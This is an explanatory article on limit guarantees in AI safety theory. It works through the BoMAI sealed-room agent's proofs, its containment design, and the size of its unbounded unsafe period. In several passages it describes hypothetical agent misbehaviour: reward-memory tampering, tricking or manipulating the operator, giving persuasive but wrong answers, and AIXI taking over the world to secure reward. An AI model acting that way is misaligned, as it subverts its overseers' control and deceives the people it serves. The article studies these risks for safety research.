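# Limit guarantees and finite resources in the safety analysis of agents

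## What does a limit guarantee about an agent say?

A limit guarantee, also called an asymptotic guarantee, is a theorem about what an artificial agent does as its running time, data or computing power grows without bound. Some AI safety researchers use such theorems to argue that a particular design would eventually be safe, for instance because an agent with enough experience would have no incentive left to gain power outside its task. The theorems mostly concern idealised agents that no existing computer could run, and they typically include no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the guaranteed behaviour. Any real agent runs for a finite time on a finite machine. Researchers disagree about how much a limit guarantee is worth for such an agent, and much of the disagreement is about exactly what the theorems cover.

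### Agents, histories and world-models

Nearly all of these theorems concern reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward. At every timestep the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent that reacts to it) returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate their definitions with what is in effect a gambling machine with two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, lever 0 does so with probability 1/3, and the player sees only the rewards.

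The history is the full record so far, such as "lever 1, paid; lever 0, not paid". A policy is a rule that turns a history into the next action, or into probabilities for it, such as "pull the lever with the better record". A world-model is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for any history and action. Two candidate world-models are enough for the machine: $\nu_1$, in which lever 1 is the good one, and $\nu_0$, in which lever 0 is.

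A Bayesian agent starts by giving each world-model a prior weight, here 1/2 each. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and rescales so that the weights add up to 1. The results are the posterior weights. After one pull of lever 1 that pays,

$$w(\nu_1\mid h)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}=\frac23,$$

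and after a second paid pull it is 4/5. Theorists want agents that could cope with almost any environment, so they replace the two candidates with an enormous set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, offer as an example all the world-models that a computer program could, roughly speaking, simulate, and they concede that the posterior may then be intractable.

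The value of a policy is the expected reward from following it from now on, with later rewards weighted less. Under the usual geometric discounting, a reward $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is somewhat below 1, and a normalising factor keeps the value between 0 and 1. On the machine, the best policy always pulls lever 1 and has value 2/3. Any other policy's shortfall is 2/3 minus its value.

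### Two agents with the same limit

Write $S_t$ for the statement that the agent acts safely at step $t$, in whatever sense of "safely" a given theorem employs. The basic limit guarantee is

$$P\big[\,\exists T\;\forall t\ge T:\;S_t\,\big]=1.$$

With probability 1, there is some time after which the agent is always safe.

Suppose one agent, Short, acts unsafely for its first 10 steps and safely ever after, while another, Long, does the same but with an unsafe period of $10^{30}$ steps. Both are valid policies, since a policy can depend on the length of the history. As Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on curiosity, one fixed policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. Both agents satisfy the guarantee, but at a billion steps per second, Long would take about 30 trillion years to reach its first safe action, more than two thousand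 times the age of the universe.

The guarantee does not reflect this difference because it concerns only the agent's behaviour in the limit. If the formula is true, it stays true when the first $10^{30}$ steps are replaced with any other behaviour. No record of what an agent did on a real machine could therefore confirm or refute it.

A finite-time bound looks similar on paper:

$$P\big[\,\forall t\ge T_0:\;S_t\,\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

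where $T_0$ and $\delta$ are actual numbers. With $T_0=1000$ and $\delta=0.01$, Short passes and Long fails. What has changed is the place of the $T$. In the limit guarantee it sits inside the brackets, so it may differ from one run of the agent to the next, and nobody needs to know it.

A limit guarantee implies that a finite-time bound exists in any single environment. The event "safe from step $T$ onwards" becomes easier to satisfy as $T$ grows, so its probability rises towards 1, and for every $\delta > 0$ there is a step $T_\delta$ at which it exceeds $1-\delta$. But the theorem doesn't give the value of $T_\delta$, which depends on the true environment, and the designer doesn't know that environment in advance. If the class of possible environments includes one with $T_\delta=10$, another with $T_\delta=10^{30}$ and so on without bound, no single value works for the whole class.

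*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI, a design for an agent in a sealed room. Its central safety theorem concerns the existence of an episode $i_0$ after which the world-model that the agent plans with is always harmless. The theorem gives no figure for $i_0$. The probability that such an episode exists reaches 1 only in the limit, as the designer makes a penalty in the agent's prior ever more severe, so any penalty a designer actually chose could leave some probability that the harmless period never begins.

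### Weaker and stronger guarantees

Some limit guarantees are weaker than "safe from some time on". *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes strong asymptotic optimality, where the agent's shortfall from the optimal value goes to 0, from weak asymptotic optimality, where only the average shortfall over time does. A weakly optimal agent can keep making errors forever. For example, an agent that pulls the wrong lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number is weakly optimal, and it makes a thousand errors in its first million steps.

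Another way to weaken the claim is to ask only that the probability of a serious error at step $t$ goes to 0. If that probability is $1/t$, independently at each step, the agent makes about 14 errors in the first million steps and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. Thompson sampling is a real example. The agent draws a world-model at random from its posterior, acts on it for a while, and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that its expected shortfall goes to 0. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an environment in which the same agent still falls short by a fixed amount infinitely often. The thesis also notes that, in general, an expected shortfall that goes to 0 neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it.

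For a yes-or-no property like $S_t$, "safe from some time on" and "only finitely many errors" mean the same thing. Both Short and Long make finitely many errors. The claim becomes stronger only if it bounds the number of errors.

A rate of convergence is often not a finite-time bound, though it sounds like one. BoMAI sometimes hands control to a human mentor in order to explore, and Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of this happening in episode $i$ is essentially $o(1/\sqrt{i})$, meaning that it eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{i}$. This rate doesn't specify when that happens. The mentor may also have to step in infinitely often, because a probability such as $i^{-0.6}$ satisfies the rate while its sum over all episodes diverges. A rate with explicit constants does give a finite-time bound. For example, if the probability of an unsafe action at step $t$ is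 at most $10/t^2$, the probability of any unsafe action after step 1000 is at most the sum of the remaining terms, which is below 1%.

Regret is the total reward an agent loses, counted from the first step, compared with the best policy in a stated class. A sublinear regret bound means that the average loss per step goes to 0. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, compares the agent only with what is still possible from where it now stands. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent which has led itself into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better there. Regret includes the reward lost by entering such a trap, so no sublinear regret bound can hold across all environments. In the standard example, given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, one first action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and a second environment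 swaps the two. Whichever action the agent picks, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the environments.

Regret has another defect as a measure of safety. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that regret, being a sum, cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many mild ones, so a medical system with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. The usual notation for regret also drops constants, which can hide large differences in safety. If each unsafe step reduces reward by one unit, Short has a regret of 10 and Long a regret of $10^{30}$, yet both are $O(1)$, the best possible growth rate.

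PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the term is used for two kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse. A commenter on the online post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* proposes a bound on time: by time $T$, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. Dann and colleagues' definition for reinforcement learning instead bounds the number of errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $F$ episodes have a shortfall above $\varepsilon$, where $F$ is a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and $1/\varepsilon$. This doesn't limit when those episodes occur, so if $F$ is 1000, the thousandth could still come at episode $10^{30}$.

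These guarantees can't be ranked so that each implies the next. A PAC agent may stay $\varepsilon/2$ short of optimal in every episode and never converge. Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ on all two-lever machines. Sublinear regret requires the agent to keep trying the lever that looks worse, in case it is actually better, while the PAC bound caps the number of such tries. To address this, they propose Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of errors for every $\varepsilon$ at once. With a suitable error bound, it implies convergence with high probability, an ordinary PAC bound and a high-probability regret bound, and they construct an algorithm that achieves it. Their setting is much simpler than the real world, with finitely many states and a fresh start every episode.

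The strongest guarantee is safety at every step with a stated probability, $P[\forall t:\,S_t]\ge 1-\delta$, which both Short and Long fail at step 1. No physical agent can achieve $\delta=0$. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the example of cosmic rays, which have a positive probability of flipping the bits in memory that would convince even a well-designed agent that people are better off dead. The post also raises the question of whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. One commenter objected to the title, since the argument shows only that stronger results are missing so far. The objection is fair, because a risk of $10^{-20}$ over a lifetime would rule out safety with probability 1 but would be too small to worry about.

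Cohen and Hutter prove a theorem of this kind. Their agent considers its most probable world-models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, then picks the policy that does best in the worst case among them, or defers to a mentor. Take an event $E$ that has never happened and that is not too hard to compute from the history. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

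$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the world-model that matches reality until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Suppose this weight is one in a million. With $\beta=0.95$ the bound comes to 50,000, and since every probability is at most 1, it excludes nothing. A true bound of this useless size is called vacuous. To bring the risk down to 1% the designer needs $\beta=1-10^{-8}$. The theorem covers safety alone, too: that the agent comes to perform at least as well as its mentor is again a limit result, and Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error along the agent's own course of action.

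### Time, computation and the planning horizon

"In the limit" can refer to at least three quantities: how long an agent has run (and so how much data it has seen), how much computation it can use on each step, and how far ahead it plans. A theorem about one of these limits implies nothing about the others.

Unlimited time does not make up for limited computation. Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal across all computable deterministic environments. For any such policy, one can build an environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the program's output, and 0 otherwise. The environment is computable because the policy is. The policy gets 0 forever, while any policy that always did the opposite would get 1 each time. The result leaves open whether a program that randomises could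 succeed. Computation does not replace data either. Before the first pull of a lever, with weights of 1/2 and 1/2, no amount of computing will reveal which lever gives the better reward.

The planning horizon depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, 99% of the weight falls on the next 44 steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ on the next 459. Some theorems let $\gamma$ approach 1. In the thread under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a commenter describes an agent that can delegate actions to a trusted advisor, and a bound by which its expected utility is nearly optimal in this limit. The limit is taken over a series of different agents, each more far-sighted and more cautious than the one before, rather than over the lifetime of a single agent.

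As an agent's discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, its discounted loss can go to 0 while its number of unsafe steps goes to infinity. Suppose the agent acts unsafely for its first $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps. At $\gamma=1-10^{-6}$, it takes 1000 unsafe steps, which account for about 0.1% of the total discount weight. At $\gamma=1-10^{-12}$, it takes a million, which account for about 0.0001%.

Whether a limit in time exists at all can depend on the horizon. Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy, though it is incomputable. If step $k$ instead has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. With these weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. So does the time the agent needs to learn whether an alternative is better, because it has to try the alternative for a whole horizon.

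Anyone who wants to rely on a limit guarantee for an agent on a real computer therefore needs to know what the agent does before the guarantee applies, how long that period lasts, and how the computing resources the safe agent needs compare with those of an unsafe agent that does the same work.

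## How is an agent proved safe in the limit?

The proof for BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, is short enough to follow in full. Cohen and colleagues set out to show that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would, and that it eventually has no incentive to gain power outside its room. According to the longer journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), nobody had shown both for any other single algorithm.

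BoMAI stands for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it is designed to address a problem with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans to collect as much reward as possible. One of these hypotheses is that the reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Since this hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's posterior. If some policy would then take over the world and permanently secure the maximum reward, AIXI will find and follow it, whatever task its designers intended.

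### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. Its actions are strings of text on a screen. After each one, the operator types a reply and enters a reward. An episode is a fixed number $m$ of these exchanges. The operator can press a button at any time to open the door, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. If $m=100$ and the operator leaves after step 60, the agent gets no reward for the last 40.

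The agent is "myopic" in that it maximises only the reward of the current episode. Together with the door, this gives the basic argument for safety. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. By then the agent has collected every reward that its plan takes into account, so it has nothing to gain from taking over the world.

This requires a room that lets no information out. An appendix sketches one: a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage (a metal shield against electromagnetic waves) around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the setup. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a nation or a large company could afford to build it. They include the operator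 for tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research agenda, and don't count the operator as a safety measure.

### Planning and exploration

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks its most probable world-model, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, and plans the policy with the highest expected reward for that episode under that model. A Bayes mixture would make the safety proof harder, because a harmful world-model with a small posterior weight would still have some influence over the plan. With a single model, it's enough that a harmful model is never the most probable.

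An agent that always follows its current best model may never discover that the model is wrong, so in some episodes BoMAI explores by letting the mentor, a human other than the operator, choose all the actions. In the comments on his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen explains that he gave this job to a human because the more sophisticated automatic methods he had considered were unsafe. A sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that produced reward.

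The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain, a measure of how far the agent expects its posterior to move if the mentor controls the episode. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the posterior stays put.) The posterior covers both the world-models and a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy.

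In the two-lever machine, suppose the agent already knows that the mentor will pull lever 1 once per episode. If the two models start with equal weight, one pull moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 whether or not the lever pays, an information gain of about 0.057. At $\eta=10$, the mentor therefore takes over with probability 0.57. Once the right model has 99.9% of the weight, the expected gain is about 0.0002, and the mentor takes over roughly once in 430 episodes.

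### Matching the mentor

Four results about the agent's performance rest on the Prior Support Assumption, which is that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor. The prior must also have finite entropy, which means roughly that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve.

Under these conditions exploration dies away, in the sense that

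$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2<\infty.$$

In any episode, the agent expects to learn at least the gain from exploring multiplied by $p_{\text{exp}}$, the probability that it explores. That probability is at most $\eta$ times the gain, so the expected learning is at least $p_{\text{exp}}^2/\eta$. The total expected learning over the whole run can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the expected sum of $p_{\text{exp}}^2$ is finite. This calculation uses the agent's own expectations, but a bound for the real environment requires dividing by the prior weight of the truth, so it may be enormous.

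The most probable world-model also becomes accurate about what happens when the mentor acts. Suppose the probability it gives to some course of events kept differing from the true probability by some $\varepsilon$. Seeing those events would then shift weight between this model and the true one, so the agent would expect to learn something by watching the mentor. Its information gain and exploration probability would both stay above some positive number, which contradicts the fact that the exploration probability goes to 0. That number depends on the lowest value that the posterior weight of the truth ever takes, which Cohen and colleagues prove is above 0 with probability 1. The agent can't find out this lowest value, so it can't tell from its information gain how accurate its predictions are.

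For the agent's own actions, the proof uses a 2009 theorem by Hutter. If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, the predictions of the most probable hypothesis converge to the truth along the sequence that the predictor actually sees. As the mentor steps in less often, BoMAI chooses its own actions in a growing share of the episodes in that sequence.

Human-level performance now takes only one more step. According to the agent's world-model, its own policy is at least as good as the mentor's, because it chose the best policy available. Both predicted values approach the real ones. If each is off by at most 0.01, the agent's real expected reward is at most 0.02 below the mentor's, and the possible gap shrinks with the errors. In symbols, with $V^{B}$ for the agent's expected reward in an episode and $V^{h}$ for the mentor's,

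$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\,\big(V^{B}-V^{h}\big)\ge 0 .$$

Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI will do vastly better than a human, because it draws every conclusion its observations support, which probably no human does.

### A dangerous model that fits every observation

None of these results covers predictions about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes, which is where the danger remains. When the operator leaves the room, the rewards of the episode are still in the computer's memory, and somebody could change them. In the world-model $\nu^\star$, the reward is the number that the operator enters, while in $\nu^\dagger$ it is the number that ends up in a certain memory cell. If an agent plans with $\nu^\dagger$, its best policy may be to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later leads to somebody overwriting the cell.

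The ratio of the two models' posterior weights is

$$\frac{w(\nu^\dagger\mid h)}{w(\nu^\star\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu^\dagger)}{w(\nu^\star)}\cdot\frac{\nu^\dagger(h)}{\nu^\star(h)},$$

where the last factor compares the probabilities that they gave to the history $h$. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, that factor is exactly 1 and the ratio never moves. If $\nu^\dagger$ starts ahead of $\nu^\star$, a thousand years of uneventful data will leave it ahead. Cohen and colleagues draw the lesson that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't by itself show that an agent will behave well. The diagram describes the real situation, and the agent plans with its model.

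A commenter on Cohen's post argued that the limit guarantee doesn't need a special defence against $\nu^\dagger$. Every attempt at tampering tests the two models against each other, and if $\nu^\dagger$ is false it loses weight, so the agent can make only finitely many attempts. Cohen replied that he wanted the agent's predictions about tampering to become harmless without the agent ever trying it. Both approaches lead to the same formula, but in the commenter's, the agent learns by doing what the design should prevent. The commenter still doubted that the first version of the design met Cohen's higher standard, since many other things could cause the same problem as the memory cell.

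### Penalising memory

If the data can't separate $\nu^\dagger$ from $\nu^\star$, the prior has to separate them. In the published versions, each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine has a working tape of only $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it also has an unlimited tape, but it can't output observations or rewards. A harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and compute later what happened there. A model like $\nu^\dagger$ has to output a reward that depends on what will happen outside after the operator leaves, so it has to simulate those events ahead of time, within the $\ell$ cells.

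The prior then makes memory expensive:

$$w(\nu)\ \propto\ \frac{1}{S^2N_S}\;\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states of the machine and $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states. The exponent measures the memory available during an episode. With $\beta=1/2$, 20 extra cells reduce a model's prior weight about a millionfold. With $\beta=0.01$, three extra cells do the same.

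Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. The match must hold for every sequence of actions, including those nobody takes. Their Space Requirements Assumption is, roughly, that any non-benign model with sufficiently accurate predictions needs more memory than $\mu$, a perfectly accurate world-model. The intuition is that any accurate model has to represent the room, and simulating the outside world as well takes additional memory.

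The next step is to show that models larger than $\mu$ eventually stay out of first place. The proof lumps all of them into a single hypothesis. If $\beta$ is small enough, $\mu$ starts with, say, more than 100 times their combined weight. To overtake it, they would have to give the data 100 times the probability that the truth gives, and the chance that they do so infinitely often is at most 1/100. Hutter's theorem supplies the other half, that the leading model eventually predicts accurately. Now suppose that a non-benign model were in the lead after both of these things had happened. It would be accurate, so by the assumption it would be larger than $\mu$, and so it could not be in the lead. Hence

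$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1 .$$

The step about memory can be strengthened. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the larger models ever overtake $\mu$ is also at most 1/100. So the unknown delay $i_0$ comes from the time the agent takes to become accurate, and a harsher memory penalty can lengthen that time. If $\mu$ needs 1000 more cells than some crude model, the data must favour $\mu$ by a factor of about $2^{1000}$ when $\beta=1/2$, and about $100^{1000}$ when $\beta=0.01$, before $\mu$ can overtake that model.

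### Evidence for the assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence about memory in the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of programs that people had trained on standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they chose the smallest neural-network agent that scored above the median, measuring size by the width of its widest hidden layer, and compared this width with the number of variables that describe the task's state. Ten tasks remained after they excluded those in which the agent sees raw pixels and those with no suitable agent. The widths ranged from 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four variables and from 64 to 128 for those with six to eleven. For the two tasks with 24 variables, the widths were 400 and 1600.

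The trend is clear, but it falls far short of establishing the assumption. Layer width is a crude proxy for memory. Several of the agents, such as the deep Q-network for Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), learn which actions lead to reward and contain no world-model. The tasks are unrelated to one another, whereas the assumption compares a room with the same room plus the world around it. The paper proposes a test of that kind as the next step and reports no existing data for it. It claims only to have shown that the assumption is testable. Even a perfect trend would allow exceptions, and a single accurate, non-benign model no larger than $\mu$ would make the assumption false.

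### How the proof changed

In 2019 the design used a speed prior to penalise computation time instead of memory, which required a more unusual room setup. After each episode, a random draw decided whether the operator would lose all memory of the episode before leaving the room. A model like $\nu^\dagger$ has to produce its rewards before the draw, but those rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, so the model has to predict the result. Each wrong prediction wastes computation on a future that doesn't happen. If the two outcomes are equally likely and a wrong prediction wastes at least 100 steps, $\nu^\dagger$ needs on average at least 50 more steps per episode than the fastest model of the $\nu^\star$ type. With a severe enough penalty on time, $\nu^\dagger$ eventually becomes less probable than that model and stays so.

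The March 2019 prior measured a world-model's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of its Turing machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the post, pointed out that this measure made the agent's behaviour at finite times very strange. In the revision of 30 May 2019, Cohen therefore counted the machine's internal states instead. He also strengthened the assumption about wasted computation, which simplified the argument.

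The May version still needed three assumptions besides Prior Support. The Useless Computation Assumption set a minimum penalty for each wrong guess. The No Grue Assumption gave a lower prior to any model that switches between procedures depending on the time or the action than to a model that uses one of them throughout. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a colour that is green until some future date and blue afterwards.) The Real-World Simulation Assumption was that any short English description of an accurate model must describe it as a simulation of something real, which seems hard to test.

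In the 2020 AAAI conference version, Cohen and his co-authors replaced the prior, dropped the amnesia, and substituted the Space Requirements Assumption for all three. The theorem became weaker in one respect. In the May version, the planning model would become benign with probability 1 once $\beta$ was below some threshold and the machines had enough spare computing time. In the 2020 version, that probability only approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to 0. The 2021 journal version keeps this form and fully specifies the prior, with a proof that its entropy is finite.

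### What the authors prove and what they suspect

In a note added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in May 2019, Cohen says he suspects the agent is unambitious for its entire lifetime. He used "asymptotically" and "unambitious" in the title because that is what he has formally shown. He had originally called the agent benign, but Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that even in the limit it would manipulate the operator's mind if doing so produced the maximum reward. Cohen suspects the agent is benign in this wider sense too, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

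Cohen and colleagues argue informally for lifetime safety. They say the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens early, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. But this lesson doesn't rule out $\nu^\dagger$, which correctly predicts that the computer stores zeros when the door opens early. The argument therefore depends on the agent staying ignorant of the outside world for as long as its model is dangerous, and nobody has proved that it would.

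The link from reward to useful work is informal too. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely fix this failure by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. They also doubt that the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, because the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. Another possibility, raised in the discussion under the post, is that the operator might come out with harmful but very persuasive ideas and spread them. Cohen answered that the agent has nothing to gain from this, so it would happen only by accident.

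Nobody could run BoMAI, because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to satisfy the Prior Support Assumption, and its planning would take a lot of computation even with a good model. Cohen and colleagues defend the work by comparing it to minimax, which chooses a move in a game by working through every possible continuation. Minimax is impractical for chess or Go, but they argue that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without it. They think AIXI has already informed practical algorithms in a similar way, and that a design for making general intelligence unambitious will suddenly matter a great deal if tractable general intelligence arrives.

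Cohen expects a practical version to replace the exhaustive planning with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. Any such change would need a separate check that the agent stays safe. He thinks the most plausible problem is that an approximation could create an opportunity for "optimization daemons", processes inside the system that pursue goals of their own. AlphaZero's developers could find out how well their approximation worked by letting it play, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error is not an option when failures are dangerous.

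## How long can the unsafe period last?

BoMAI's safety theorem gives no figure for $i_0$, the episode after which the agent always plans with a harmless model. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai asked whether anyone could derive a concrete bound on this delay, and whether it was exponential or something more reasonable. Cohen replied that an appendix came closest to discussing this, and that he hadn't yet thought it through very carefully. Parts of the argument do yield numbers, which are enormous.

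### A model with its answers worked out in advance

In the first version of the design, from March 2019, the prior weight of a world-model was roughly

$$w(\nu)\ \propto\ 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\beta^{\,t}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the model's Turing machine, $t$ is the number of computation steps the model may take per episode, and $\beta<1$ is the penalty for each step. The time the program takes to write the description doesn't count.

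Christiano put numbers into this formula. An accurate physical model has to simulate a human for a whole episode, so he assumed that it needs at least $10^{15}$ steps, which he considered conservative. He took $\beta$ to be 0.999 at most and thought the design would need a much lower value. Even at 0.999, the penalty is

$$0.999^{\,10^{15}}\approx e^{-10^{12}},$$

which is as bad for the model as 1.4 trillion extra bits of description.

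Another model can use the same physics with an added instruction. Before the first episode, it computes the predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and stores them in a table. No physical memory could hold this table, but the prior counts only the length of the short program that generates it. During an episode the model only looks up its answers, which takes few steps, so it avoids almost all of the penalty. Stating the instruction and the number $N$ adds only a few bits to the program.

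Very large values of $N$ can have short descriptions. Writing $10^{100}$ takes a few characters, and $10^{10^{100}}$ takes a few more. The intended model, which simulates the physics afresh in each episode, takes the lead only when the agent has run past the end of every table that can be specified in fewer than about $10^{12}$ bits. Christiano's threshold for $N$ is therefore $BB(10^{12})$, where the busy beaver number $BB(n)$ is the largest number that any $n$-bit program can output before it halts. $BB(n)$ grows faster than any computable function. A common variant counts the steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before halting. The maximum is 6 steps for two states, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. For six states it exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

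The safety proof of that version relied on the speed penalty to rank harmful models such as $\nu^\dagger$ below harmless ones. But a harmful model can have a table too, so the penalty gives no protection until the tables run out. This delay is consistent with the theorem, but Christiano remarked that the tables would run out long after the agent had become incredibly smart.

Cohen accepted the calculation. He recalled thinking about precomputed answers, but not noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. He put the chance that harmful hypotheses would dominate at about 1/5, which he called very high for all practical purposes, and conceded the point. Christiano later received $90 of the prize money for the argument.

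Cohen first considered fixing this by also penalizing the time spent writing the description, at a lower rate. In May he instead adopted a count of internal states, which penalizes tables because a machine with a built-in table needs states for all of its entries. He had earlier been wary of a similar measure, the length of the machine's description, because the leading models would then be small universal machines. These can run any program, so choosing one would defeat the purpose of planning with a single model.

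### The exploration bound in numbers

The proof that BoMAI's exploration dies away does contain a finite-time bound, although Cohen and colleagues use it only to show that a sum is finite:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

$\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model, and $w(\pi^h)$ is that of the mentor's true policy.

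Suppose that the true world-model and the mentor's policy each take 1,000 bits to specify, so each has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. This assumption favors the bound, since 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text. The divisor is then $2^{-2000}$, and the bound is about $10^{602}$ times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the sum over the first $N$ episodes can't exceed $N$. If $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is at least 1, the bound is therefore vacuous for the first $10^{602}$ episodes. An agent that had run one episode per second since the Big Bang would have completed about $4\times10^{17}$ episodes.

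The memory penalty in the journal version makes the bound worse. With $\beta=1/2$, each cell of working memory halves the true model's weight, so a model that needs eight billion cells, about a gigabyte, has a weight below $2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The safety theorem requires $\beta$ to approach 0, and the bound grows without limit as it does.

BoMAI might explore very little even though the upper bound is vacuous. Averaged over all the worlds and mentors in the agent's prior, the expected sum is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, which could be a few thousand. The true world and mentor contribute to this average in proportion to their prior weight. The bound is so large because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the exploration happens in the true world and none in any other.

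In the two-lever machine, with equal weights, a known mentor and $\eta=10$, the bound is $10\times\ln 2\div\frac12$, or about 14. The actual expected sum is about 2.9. So the bound is informative when the truth has a weight of 1/2, though it is nearly five times the actual sum.

Nor does less exploration mean that the agent has become accurate. Suppose its model is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more about the probability of some course of events when the mentor acts. Cohen and colleagues prove that the exploration probability is then at least

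$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac12\,\eta\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon})^2\},$$

where $z$ is the lowest weight that the true pair of world-model and mentor policy ever has. That includes its prior weight, so in the 1,000-bit example $z^3$ is at most $2^{-6000}$. As far as this proof goes, the agent could be badly wrong about the mentor's episodes while exploring with a probability below $10^{-1800}$.

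### Averaging the models or picking one

BoMAI plans with its most probable world-model rather than the Bayes mixture. In the limit, this loses no accuracy on the events it sees, because both converge to the truth. But their error bounds at finite times differ exponentially.

If the truth takes $n$ bits, its prior weight is $2^{-n}$, so the mixture gives any history at least $2^{-n}$ times the probability that the truth gives it. A predictor's loss is the sum of $-\ln p$ over all steps, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture's expected loss exceeds the truth's by at most $n\ln 2$, or about $0.69n$. For a 1,000-bit truth, the expected excess over an infinite run is therefore at most about 693. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved that the corresponding bounds for the most probable model grow with $2^n$, and that in some cases the errors are that large.

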